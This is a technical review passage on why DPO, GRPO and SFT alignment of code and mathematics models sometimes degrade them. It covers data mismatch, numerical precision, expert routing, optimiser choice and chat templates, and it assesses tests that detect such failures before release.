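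The starting probability of the rejected answer may matter more. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, training was most stable when the rejected answers started with a probability of 0.12 and less stable when they started at 0.02. A model's own answers usually start with a higher probability than answers from elsewhere, so a preference dataset could suit one model better than another because it is closer to what that model would write.

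Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models of the same design. The chosen answers from outside were the dataset's solutions, and the rejected answers from outside came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the share of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
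| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models improved most with their own answers. When the preferred and rejected answers both came from outside, the smaller model lost 5.4 points and the larger one gained 2.1. This is close to the comparison needed here, because both models learned from the same pairs. The larger model may have given the outside solutions a higher probability to begin with, but Yan and colleagues don't establish the cause. The test set included 2,000 MATH problems, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the smaller model's loss, though it could explain the larger model's gain.

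Wei and colleagues ran a cross-model test on code, though only with SFT. They had five base models generate training data, then fine-tuned models on each other's data as well as their own. Four of them scored higher with their own data than with data from the next-best model, by two to six problems out of 164. Data from a much stronger model could be better still, as when StarCoder2-3B scored 35.4% with its own data and 42.1% with data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Every combination beat the base model, so for SFT, mismatched data reduced the gain but did no harm.

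Preference optimisation seems more easily harmed by another model's data, since DPO on such pairs made DeepSeek-Coder worse on most of Miao and colleagues' tests. The source of the data may also explain why their results conflict with those of Yin and colleagues. Miao and colleagues found that DPO worked better than SFT when models trained on their own answers, from which they could learn little new through SFT. Yin and colleagues drew their pairs from human solutions and three large code models, and SFT did better on all six models they tested. The table gives their pass@5 results on 500 APPS problems, including results for APO, their own mixed method.

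| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% | 22.0% |

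With DPO alone, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 23 more problems and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved three fewer, a loss small enough to be due to chance. Adding DPO after SFT lowered five scores and left the sixth unchanged, much as it did with CodeLlama. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B improved under DPO even though Yin and colleagues describe falling log-probabilities for the small Qwen models as well as for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. It is also unclear how many of the rejected programs were wrong. The paper reports removing failing programs before building the pairs, which would leave correct programs on both sides.

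A mismatch can also arise when a model rarely solves the training problems. In their APPS experiments, Xu and colleagues had each model write five programs per problem, and used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer when none of the five was correct. A weaker model therefore trained on more answers it had not written. After iterative DPO, pass@5 on introductory problems fell by 9.1 points for Code Llama 7B, 0.7 for the 13B model and 4.4 for the 34B model. This explanation fits the 7B model's larger drop, but it doesn't explain why the 34B model lost more than the smaller 13B model.

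Training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that the chosen ones become more likely either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped refusing after training on pairs in which it had written both answers. When Razin and colleagues instead used refusals and non-refusals from a range of other models, the chosen answers became more likely. In that case, a clear difference between the two answers mattered more than which model had written them.

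CHES depends on both the text and the model's internal states, so the same two functions could score as almost identical in one model and quite different in another. This would explain why one dataset harms only some models, but Razin and colleagues used the score to compare pairs within a single model. Nobody has shown that a model with higher average scores on a dataset is harmed more than a model with lower ones.

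Yin and colleagues' finding about the most likely output suggests that the effect of DPO may also depend on how often that output is correct. If DPO concentrates probability on a model's most likely answer, pass@1 could rise when that answer is usually correct. When it is usually wrong, the model would lose correct answers it previously gave some of the time. Testing this would require recording, before training, how often each model's most likely program passes the tests.

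### Changing the loss or the data

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, as BoNBoN does. In the worked example, the fall from −20 to −25 would increase this term by 5, while DPO's own loss improved by only 0.45, so even a modest weight on the term would discourage the fall. Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented the drop in refusals. In the ten-model study, however, seven models solved fewer HumanEval problems with BoNBoN than with DPO.

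Removing similar pairs raised the refusal rate by more than the SFT term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the problem returned when they kept more. For code, this filtering could discard the pairs that isolate a single mistake.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of filtering preference pairs when training Llama 2 7B to give safe answers. DPO alone produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, and SFT on the safe responses beforehand raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. That last step made the answers much less helpful, because the model could no longer learn from those pairs which of two safe answers was more useful.

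Yan and colleagues instead gave the rejected answer its own, smaller β, which slows the fall in that answer's probability. This beat ordinary DPO on their mathematics tests. In a test of writing poems with strict rules of form, with the chosen answer's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's β below about 0.08 no longer brought consistent gains. If the rejected answer's β is too small, the method behaves much like SFT.

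Target-DPO, a 2025 method, applies the preference signal to selected tokens instead of the whole program. This suits the list-task pair, where a single character is wrong and the rest of the faulty function is worth keeping. It would be harder to apply when the two programs use different algorithms, because the error may not correspond to particular tokens.

APO, the mixed method in the table, adjusts the balance between the two losses during training:

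loss = α × DPO loss + (1 − α) × SFT loss

Here α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen answer's tokens. For a 100-token function with a log-probability of −20, α is e^−0.2, or 0.82. If the log-probability falls to −25, α drops to 0.78, and the SFT term's weight, 1 − α, rises only from 0.18 to 0.22. Yin and colleagues intend SFT to dominate early in training, but DPO may dominate from the start because most tokens in a program are easy to predict.

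APO made the chosen programs more likely, as intended, and beat DPO alone on five of the six models in pass@5. It never beat plain SFT on that measure, matching it on two models and scoring lower on four, although Yin and colleagues say that APO consistently matches or surpasses existing strategies. It did better when the goal was efficient code, where a faster program than the chosen one may exist. On that task, it beat SFT followed by DPO on five of the six models, mostly by small margins. Three of APO's efficiency scores, including the one behind its largest gain, are not multiples of 0.2%, though they should be if each of the 500 problems counts equally.

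## Architecture, tokenisers and numerical precision as causes

Alignment can also fail because of how developers built the model or because of the software that trains it. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from engineering papers and developers' own reports. If a run that used to collapse succeeds after a developer changes one thing, that is evidence that the thing they changed caused the collapse. A developer's explanation of a failure is very weak evidence if no second run tested it. Even a successful fix can mislead if it changes several things at once, and developers seldom publish fixes that didn't work.

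### Two programs with the same weights

In reinforcement learning, a model alternates between writing answers and learning from them, and developers normally use different software for each step. A generation engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, produces the answers, and a training engine calculates the updates. Both engines load the same weights, but they add long lists of numbers in different orders and round along the way, so the probabilities they compute for the same token differ slightly.

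How much the order of addition changes a result depends on the number format. Most developers use BF16, a 16-bit format with a very wide range but little precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has a maximum of about 66,000, but its next number after 1 is about 1.00098. Suppose a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice. In BF16, each addition rounds back down to 1, so the answer is 1. If the program adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. In FP16, both orders give 1.0059.

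Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that these rounding errors are the root cause of many collapses in reinforcement learning. The update assumes that the answers were sampled from the training engine's probabilities. If the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the training engine gives it 0.1, that token turns up twice as often as the update assumes. The errors also build up over an answer. If each token's probability is off by about 1% in a random direction, the probability of an 8,000-token answer will typically be off by a factor of about 2.4. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

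To test whether this matters for training, a 1.5B reasoning model answered each MATH problem 40 times, and the 1,460 problems it solved in 20% to 80% of attempts were kept as ones it could learn. Lack of support therefore can't explain a failure on this set. In BF16, GRPO reached 73% accuracy on these problems in one training framework and 84% in another, then got worse. The only BF16 method that stayed stable discards answers to which the training engine assigns more than three times the probability that the generation engine does. With this method, accuracy rose slowly and reached 95%. Training in FP16 reached 99%, and the model scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the stable BF16 method.

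Two further tests support this explanation. Without any training, the model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and a 32-bit format, so FP16 doesn't simply produce better answers. Training in BF16 also stayed stable when the generation engine used 32-bit numbers, although generation then took nearly three times as long. Because the training engine still used BF16, this suggests that the problem was the disagreement between the engines.

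Switching from BF16 to FP16 also helped other models. Qi and colleagues used both formats to train OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model that Wang and colleagues had mid-trained for mathematics. The BF16 run became unstable after about 150 steps, while the FP16 run continued smoothly. Longer answers increase the numerical mismatch, so rounding may also have contributed to the instability that Wang and colleagues blamed on long worked answers. Qi and colleagues didn't repeat those runs, so it's unclear how much rounding contributed.

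FP16 can round small values to zero, so trainers multiply the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor. Values in very large models might also exceed FP16's upper limit, and Qi and colleagues don't claim that the format is the best choice for every model.

### How expert routing amplifies small errors

Rounding errors do more damage in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models than in ordinary (dense) models, which use all their weights for every token. An MoE model divides parts of its layers into blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and activates only the highest-scoring few. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token.

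Suppose the router activates two of four experts, and the generation engine gives them scores of 2.000, 1.501, 1.500 and 0.200. The first two experts run, and the usual formula for combining their outputs gives them weights of 62% and 38%. If rounding in the training engine changes the second score to 1.499, the third expert replaces the second. This difference of 0.002 changes the source of 38% of the layer's output. A dense model has no such cutoff, so the same error would change its output only slightly.

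In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens differently in training and inference. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine SGLang, then ran the same text through the training engine. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The average divergence between the two engines' probabilities was 0.00154, compared with 0.00064 for the dense model Qwen3-8B.

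Their fix, rollout routing replay, records which experts the generation engine selected and makes the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still calculates how much weight each expert gets, so the router can still learn. Replay reduced the divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level. The table shows its effect on reinforcement learning with GRPO. The mathematics scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the software score is for SWE-bench Verified.

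| Starting model and task | GRPO: best score | GRPO: step at collapse | GRPO with replay: best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | 61.69 | 105 | 70.73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B after SFT, mathematics | 62.23 | 60 | 71.83 |
| The same, with eight updates per batch | 48.84 | 120 | 68.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software repairs | 31.80 | 90 | 38.60 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite after SFT, mathematics | 23.55 | 100 | 26.43 |

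None of the runs with replay collapsed. This is good evidence that routing caused the collapses, because replay changes only which experts the training engine uses. The mathematics scores are harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues report the highest score at any point in a run, which favors runs that last longer. Replay reduced training speed by only about 3%.

The choice of experts also changes as the model learns. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that each reinforcement learning update changed about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used for the same answer. GRPO uses the ratio between each token's probabilities before and after the update, and a switch of experts can change this ratio sharply.

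Suppose one token in a 4,000-token answer becomes twice as likely, so the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 2. In Zheng and colleagues' settings, GRPO clips ratios above 1.27, which removes the token from the update if the answer earned an above-average reward. If the reward was below average, this upper limit doesn't apply and the token counts double. Many such jumps add noise to training, and the Qwen team found that GRPO did not converge properly on this model unless they calculated the ratios using the experts chosen by the old version of the model.

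Their alternative, GSPO, calculates one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. In the example, this is 2^(1/4000), or about 1.0002, which is within their GSPO limit of 1.0004. GSPO trained stably without any replay, and a separate group, Ma and colleagues, found the same. In Ma and colleagues' runs with eight updates per batch, GSPO without replay reached 66.76 and did not collapse. With replay, GRPO reached 68.05 and GSPO reached 69.00.

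According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), replaying the training engine's own earlier choices of expert deals only with changes caused by updates, while replaying the generation engine's choices also deals with disagreement between the engines. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as the most important MoE-specific change for keeping reinforcement learning stable. That model activates only one expert at a time, so a switch replaces the expert's entire contribution. Small numerical differences still caused switches after the developers had adjusted the precision. According to *PR2* (2026), recorded choices also go out of date as the router learns, and the paper proposes predicting how the router will change.

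Routing can't explain the losses in the ten-model alignment study or the gap between Qwen and Llama under reinforcement learning, because all the models compared were dense. Number formats can't explain the losses in the alignment study either, because its models learned from stored answers, with no generation engine producing new ones during training.

### Changing the optimiser after pretraining

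An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update about equally strong in every direction. The developers of very large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used Muon for pretraining, but most open models were pretrained with Adam or AdamW.

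The choice of optimiser has a lasting effect on a model's weights. Suppose a model needs two weights, a and b, such that 3a + b = 10. Many pairs would work. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove which solutions simplified versions of Adam and Muon reach on this kind of problem when they start from zero. The simplified Adam ends at a = b = 2.5, which keeps the larger weight as small as possible. The simplified Muon ends at a = 3 and b = 1, which minimises the sum of the squared weights. Both solutions are exact, but later training with the other optimiser could disturb them.

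Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-parameter language models to similar general scores, one with Muon and one with Adam. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text with both optimisers, using the best learning rate for each combination. Each model did best with the optimiser it was pretrained with, though the differences were small. The Muon model's perplexity fell to 0.716 times its starting value with Muon and 0.739 times with Adam, while the Adam model's fell to 0.710 times with Adam and 0.719 times with Muon. The best learning rate was also lower when fine-tuning used a different optimiser from pretraining, so a rate that suits one base model could damage another.

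Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with Adam. It scored 61.7% on GSM8K after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon, but the difference on HumanEval was only about two problems. They had no Muon-pretrained Llama for comparison, so Muon may simply be worse at this kind of fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) give some support to this explanation in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. They used the same optimiser throughout for two small GPT-2 models and found that Muon's advantage after pretraining could disappear after fine-tuning on mathematics. They suspect that models trained with Muon memorise examples more readily than they learn patterns.

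The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported the mismatch in 2025 after fine-tuning two versions of its Moonlight model, but its results are also ambiguous. The version pretrained with Muon did better with Muon on all four benchmarks, including HumanEval, where it scored 57.3% with Muon and 52.4% with AdamW. The version pretrained with AdamW should have done better with AdamW, but did so only on GSM8K, by 64.6% to 62.1%. It did better with Muon on the other three, though not always by much. Most of these results could be explained equally well by Muon being the better optimiser for fine-tuning. Moonshot also used the same learning rate schedule for all four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning optimiser.

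The evidence for an effect on forgetting is clearer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both GPT-2 models on mathematics, instructions and code, over a range of learning rates. For the same amount of learning, fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining always caused less forgetting than fine-tuning with the other. They explain this with the same curvature formula that Watts and colleagues used for overtraining. In their account, each optimiser affects how steeply the loss rises in different directions around the final weights, and later updates from the same optimiser are more likely to avoid the steep directions.

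Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model also helps. LoRA does this by keeping the original weights frozen, as its variant QLoRA did with CodeLlama. In Qu and colleagues' tests, LoRA reduced the harm from mismatched optimisers by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% for the Adam-pretrained one. With LoRA, Llama 2's GSM8K scores were almost identical under the two optimisers, at about 59.6%. LoRA can limit the damage from a mismatch, but Liu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning with the matching optimiser beat it on both learning and forgetting, provided the learning rate was low enough.

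### Special tokens and chat templates

A tokeniser usually reserves special tokens for the structure of a conversation, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that ends the model's answer. A chat template formats the conversation with these tokens. If a token never appears in the pretraining text, the base model cannot have learned what it means.

A model represents each input token as a vector of numbers. If a model uses separate vectors for input and output, and its pretraining text never contains the end-of-turn marker, the marker's input vector gets no useful training and carries little more information than its random starting values. The model also learns to give the marker a very low probability as the next token, because it never appears in the text. The model therefore begins alignment with almost meaningless input at the boundaries between turns, and it almost never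 produces the marker that the software uses as a signal to stop.

SFT can correct both problems because the markers appear in every example. Reinforcement learning on a base model may not correct them if every answer runs to the length limit and so earns no reward. LoRA may leave the problem in place if the trainer doesn't apply it to the token vectors. Qu and colleagues left those vectors out when they used LoRA on T5, an older Google model.

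This mechanism follows from how training works, but it is only a candidate explanation for any particular failure. A convincing test would be to repair the vectors for the markers in a failing run, change nothing else, and see whether the run recovers.

There is better evidence that an unfamiliar template can make a base model score below its ability, as Qwen's official template did in *Reasoning or Memorization*. A base model that already works well with its template would seem to gain less from the same training, because it has no such loss to recover.

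Mid-training can familiarise a model with a chat template before alignment begins. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes training a 3B model, before SFT, for four passes over 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning in ChatML, a common chat format. Hugging Face does not report giving the same SFT to a checkpoint from before this stage, which would show how much the preparation helped.

### How SmolLM3 lost and recovered its long-context ability

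The reasoning stage seems to have weakened SmolLM3's handling of long inputs. Before that stage, Hugging Face had trained the model on 100 billion tokens to extend its maximum input from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. After it, they applied SFT and then anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that differs from the APO method of Yin and colleagues. The model improved at mathematics, science, code and instruction following, but its scores fell on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs.

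Hugging Face traced the loss to the reasoning stage. It also noted that the preference data contained no examples longer than 24,000 tokens, because most of its reasoning examples were shorter. With either cause, the loss would be ordinary forgetting.

To recover the model's skill with long inputs, the developers averaged the weights of several checkpoints from the preference stage. They then took a weighted average of the result (90%) and an earlier mid-training checkpoint that still handled long inputs well (10%). The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and kept its performance on other tasks.

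A change this small would not be expected to restore the whole loss. Merging leaves 90% of the distance between the old and new weights. Under the curvature formula, damage grows with the square of that distance, so 81% of the damage should remain. But the formula describes average prediction error, and a benchmark score could recover suddenly once that error falls below some level. Averaging the checkpoints may also have contributed to the recovery.

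The recovery confirms that later training caused the loss and that the loss was reversible. It doesn't show which stage was responsible, because merging partly undoes every change made since the older checkpoint, and Hugging Face published no RULER scores for the individual stages.

### Separating the model from the software

One way to tell these causes apart is to keep the weights fixed, change the software, and see whether the failure disappears. By this test, the number format is a software cause, since Qi and colleagues stabilised models from several families without altering the models. Expert routing failures involve both the model and the software. The cutoff between experts is part of the base model's architecture, but much of the trouble comes from two engines placing the same expert on different sides of it. A researcher who ran the same recipe on a dense model and an MoE model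 could easily conclude that the MoE model was incompatible with reinforcement learning, when replay would have fixed the failure.

The weights can also affect how soon a software problem appears. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics runs with one update per batch, the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed at step 105 and the SFT version at step 60. A method that reweights tokens to correct for the mismatch prevented the base version's collapse but only delayed the SFT version's collapse to step 105. Both versions have the same architecture, so SFT may have made the model more sensitive to the mismatch, though each result comes from a single run.

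The effects of the optimiser and of unfamiliar tokens are properties of the base model, because pretraining leaves them in the weights that other developers download. Developers can compensate by using the same optimiser or training the unfamiliar tokens first, but only if they know how the model was made. SmolLM3's loss came from later training, which might have caused a similar loss in another base model.

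Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues found in *Cracks in the Foundation* that four seemingly minor architectural choices in dense models affect how well later training extends the length of input they can use. This shows that small differences in design can change how a model responds to further training, but extending input length is not alignment, so the result doesn't confirm Sivapiran and Uddin's claim about CodeLlama's architecture.

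## Tests that detect the failure before release

A developer can test for a bad match between a base model and an alignment method before, during, and after alignment training. Early tests are cheap but only predict the damage. Measuring the actual damage requires late tests, and by then the developer has paid for the training.

### Reproducing the published score

The developer should first run the starting model on a benchmark where it has a published score, using the prompt format the model's creators intended. If the two scores differ greatly, the evaluation is probably broken, in which case any gain or loss measured from that starting score is meaningless. This check would have revealed to Sivapiran and Uddin that two of their CodeLlama starting scores were implausibly low, the base version's on HumanEval and the instruction-tuned version's on CODAL-Bench. On HumanEval, the model only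 has to generate 164 short answers.

It also helps to count the answers that the grading program can't read. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On many of the problems the model rarely solved, part of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the model learning to put its final answer in a box. The share of answers without a boxed result correlated with the gain at only 0.26, so format explained a small part of the improvement. A developer who doesn't measure that share will credit all of the improvement to reasoning.

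Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few solved examples to teach the format, and cut off the output when a model ran on into the next question. They gave instruction-tuned models their chat templates and no examples. This gives each model a fair chance, but base and instruction-tuned models then get different prompts, which may account for some of the measured difference between them.

Even a correct starting score is of little use for predicting what alignment will do. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten base models with the aligned versions their developers released. The base models' HumanEval scores had a rank correlation of −0.394 with the aligned models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With ten models, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time.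 HumanEval was therefore uninformative, and the negative correlation is no reason to prefer a base model that does badly on it. RepoBench, which tests code completion using other files in the same project, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.830.

### Sampling answers to the training prompts

Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, so the next test is to draw many answers from the base model and see how many prompts it ever solves. These should be the prompts it will train on. Qu found the rare successes that explained Gemma's improvement only among the training prompts, because the held-out set was too small to show any.

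Sampling 64 answers to each of 2,000 prompts produces 128,000 answers. That is a lot for a screening test, but it involves no training, and the same answers give pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64. If all 64 answers to a prompt fail, this only rules out success rates above about 4.6% for that prompt, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% would take about 1,000 answers. The share of prompts with at least one success is more useful than the result for any single prompt, because training on the prompts with a success can help with similar problems.

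Some successes will be lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random has about a 6% chance of hitting it at least once in 64 attempts. Qu recommends reading a random sample of the correct answers to estimate how many rest on valid reasoning. For code, weak tests cause the same problem, and the natural check is to run stricter tests.

Qu also proposes giving the model the first few steps of a known solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If a model never writes the list function on its own but usually finishes it when given the loop and the test for even positions, it probably has the separate skills but can't combine them. Examples of complete solutions should then help. If it fails even when given most of the function, it may lack one of the skills.

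Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. They suggest using the score as a quick diagnostic. But later checkpoints were better overall, so this doesn't show that pass@k predicts how much a model will gain. The score also can't rule out failure, since runs from the same early checkpoint could succeed or fail depending on the random seed.

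If someone has already aligned the same base model, their results may help predict how a new run will turn out. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* reports that separate reinforcement learning runs tended to improve performance on the same problems, and that results from existing aligned versions predicted those gains better than signals measured before the run. The experiments used two 1.5B models and mathematics problems, so the finding may not carry over to larger models or to code.

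All of these sampling tests mainly warn that reinforcement learning won't improve a model. They are poor tests for decline.

### Testing a base model as a coding agent

For long tasks, Yu and colleagues start the base model partway through a task that a stronger model has already solved. Sampling whole solutions doesn't work because most base models can't make the many correct tool calls an agent needs to make. Their pass@k is therefore close to zero, even when they later become good agents.

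They replay the stronger model's session and run the tests after every change to the code. The decisive step is the first change after which the tests pass. Suppose an agent reads four files, makes an edit that fails, makes a second edit that passes, and then tidies up the comments. The second edit is the decisive step, and the base model sees everything that came before it. Yu and colleagues measure three things at that point:

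- How probable the base model finds the successful edit, in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models with different tokenisers. If the edit is 400 bytes long and the model gives it a probability of 2^−200, the score is 0.5. Lower is better.
- How often the model picks the successful edit from four options, when the other three fail the tests.
- Whether any of 16 continuations written by the base model passes the tests.

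The three measures had rank correlations of 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988 with the aligned models' SWE-bench Verified scores. With ten models, a correlation of 0.988 means that only one pair of neighbours in the ranking was in the wrong order. Averaging the first measure over every step gave a lower correlation, 0.915, than scoring only the decisive step.

These figures are impressive for tests that need no training, though the tests do need successful sessions from strong models and a working test environment for every task. But they predict a model's final score, and a developer worried about degradation wants to know how alignment will change that score. Ten different base models, aligned in different ways, will differ greatly in overall strength, so a test that picks up overall strength will rank them well but may still miss a model that a particular recipe would harm. The second and third measures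 also used sessions from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark they were predicting, while the first used sessions from DeepSWE.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests a related idea, RuDE, which scores a base model on how well it tells better answers from worse ones. To check RuDE's predictions, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on three Qwen models with a medical benchmark, and the results broadly followed the predicted order. Three models would match that order by chance one time in six, so this is very weak support.

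### Adding noise to the weights

The last test before alignment measures how fragile the model is. The developer copies the model, adds a small random number to every weight, and checks how much the loss on ordinary text rises. Repeating this with several noise strengths and several random draws takes far less compute than even a short training run.

Springer and colleagues used this test to show that longer pretraining makes models more fragile. They scaled the noise to the spread of the weights' random initial values, so weights that started out larger received more noise.

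The noise test can be a poor estimate of how much fine-tuning will raise the loss, because random noise pushes the weights in every direction, while fine-tuning favors some directions. In the model with two weights whose curvatures are 2 and 50, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight raises the loss by ½ × 0.1² × (2 + 50), or 0.26 on average. Fine-tuning that moved only the first weight, by 0.2, would raise the loss by 0.04, but moving only the second weight by the same amount would raise it by 1.

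The controlled evidence also comes from very small models, and Springer and colleagues give no threshold above which a model is too fragile to align. The test is most useful for comparing checkpoints of one model. Comparing model families is harder because the right amount of noise depends on how each developer initialised the weights. If a model turns out to be sensitive, it makes sense to try lower learning rates before rejecting it.

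### A short supervised pilot

Sivapiran and Uddin recommend stopping early if a model's score falls during SFT, because only 25% of the models whose scores fell recovered fully. They don't say how many models this covers, but the percentage matches their HumanEval results. The table shows the change in the number of problems solved, out of 164, compared with the model before any training.

| Model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and BoNBoN |
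|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-coder-1.3b, instruction-tuned | −7 | 0 | −4 |
| deepseek-coder-7b, base | −6 | −4 | −8 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | −5 | −8 | −11 |
| CodeLlama-7b, base | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b, base | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| CodeLlama-7b, instruction-tuned | +3 | −3 | −5 |
| deepseek-coder-7b, instruction-tuned | +3 | +2 | −4 |
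| Llama-3-8B, base | +16 | +26 | +24 |

Four models' scores fell during SFT. One of them, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, dropped from 0.665 to 0.622, then returned to 0.665 with DPO but reached only 0.640 with BoNBoN. One recovery out of four is consistent with a true recovery rate from about 1% to 81%.

The rule separates the models to some extent. For the models that fell during SFT, 7 of the 8 final scores are below the starting score, compared with 3 of 12 for the others. But DPO and BoNBoN both continued from the SFT model, so any loss at that stage carries over unless later training reverses it. The two groups gained almost the same amount during preference optimisation, an average of 0.25 problems for the models that had fallen and 0.33 for the others. Preference optimisation therefore usually won't repair a drop during SFT, which is a good reason to fix the SFT, but the drop isn't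 evidence that the model is incompatible with DPO or BoNBoN.

The rule would also have missed CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, the model that Sivapiran and Uddin call incompatible. It solved three more problems after SFT than before, and fell below its starting score only afterward. Its CODAL-Bench rating dropped at the SFT stage, but that rating was suspect from the start.

The rule would have raised a false alarm on CODAL-Bench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rating fell by 0.27 points during SFT, but a developer who stopped there would have missed the largest quality gain in the study.

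All these figures come from the full SFT stage of about 120,000 steps, so they don't show that a short pilot would have revealed the same drops. A pilot is still worth running, because training on a few thousand examples at three or four learning rates takes little compute compared with a full run. If the score falls only at the highest rate, the rate is the likely cause, as in Singhal and colleagues' mid-training runs. A fall at every rate is more worrying, because it suggests a problem with the data or the model.

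### High SFT scores that mislead

A good score after SFT also doesn't reliably predict a good score after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Models trained for up to eight epochs on the same SFT examples scored higher after SFT than models trained for two, but lower after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples also raised the SFT score quickly but left less room for improvement during reinforcement learning. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily without learning much that helps with hard problems.

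Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. One was the loss on SFT examples held back from training, which eventually rises when a model sees the same examples too many times. The other was pass@64. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the score after reinforcement learning.

| Measured after SFT | Same data source: Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same data source: Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Different selections: Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Different selections: Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct |
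|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In the first two columns, the SFT runs differed in how many examples they used and how many passes they made over them. In the last two, they used different selections of examples, such as the shortest or the longest. Held-out loss doesn't work there because the selections differ in difficulty, so a higher loss may only mean harder text.

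Measuring held-out loss takes almost no compute, so Kang and colleagues suggest using it first to discard models with both a low score and a high loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. They estimated pass@64 from 256 answers per problem, or 128,000 long answers for MATH-500 alone. That still takes much less compute than the reinforcement learning runs, which took up to five days each.

One study ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each recipe and reported the best result. This suits a team that can repeat its runs, but it hides failures, since a recipe that collapsed in three runs and worked in the fourth would look fine.

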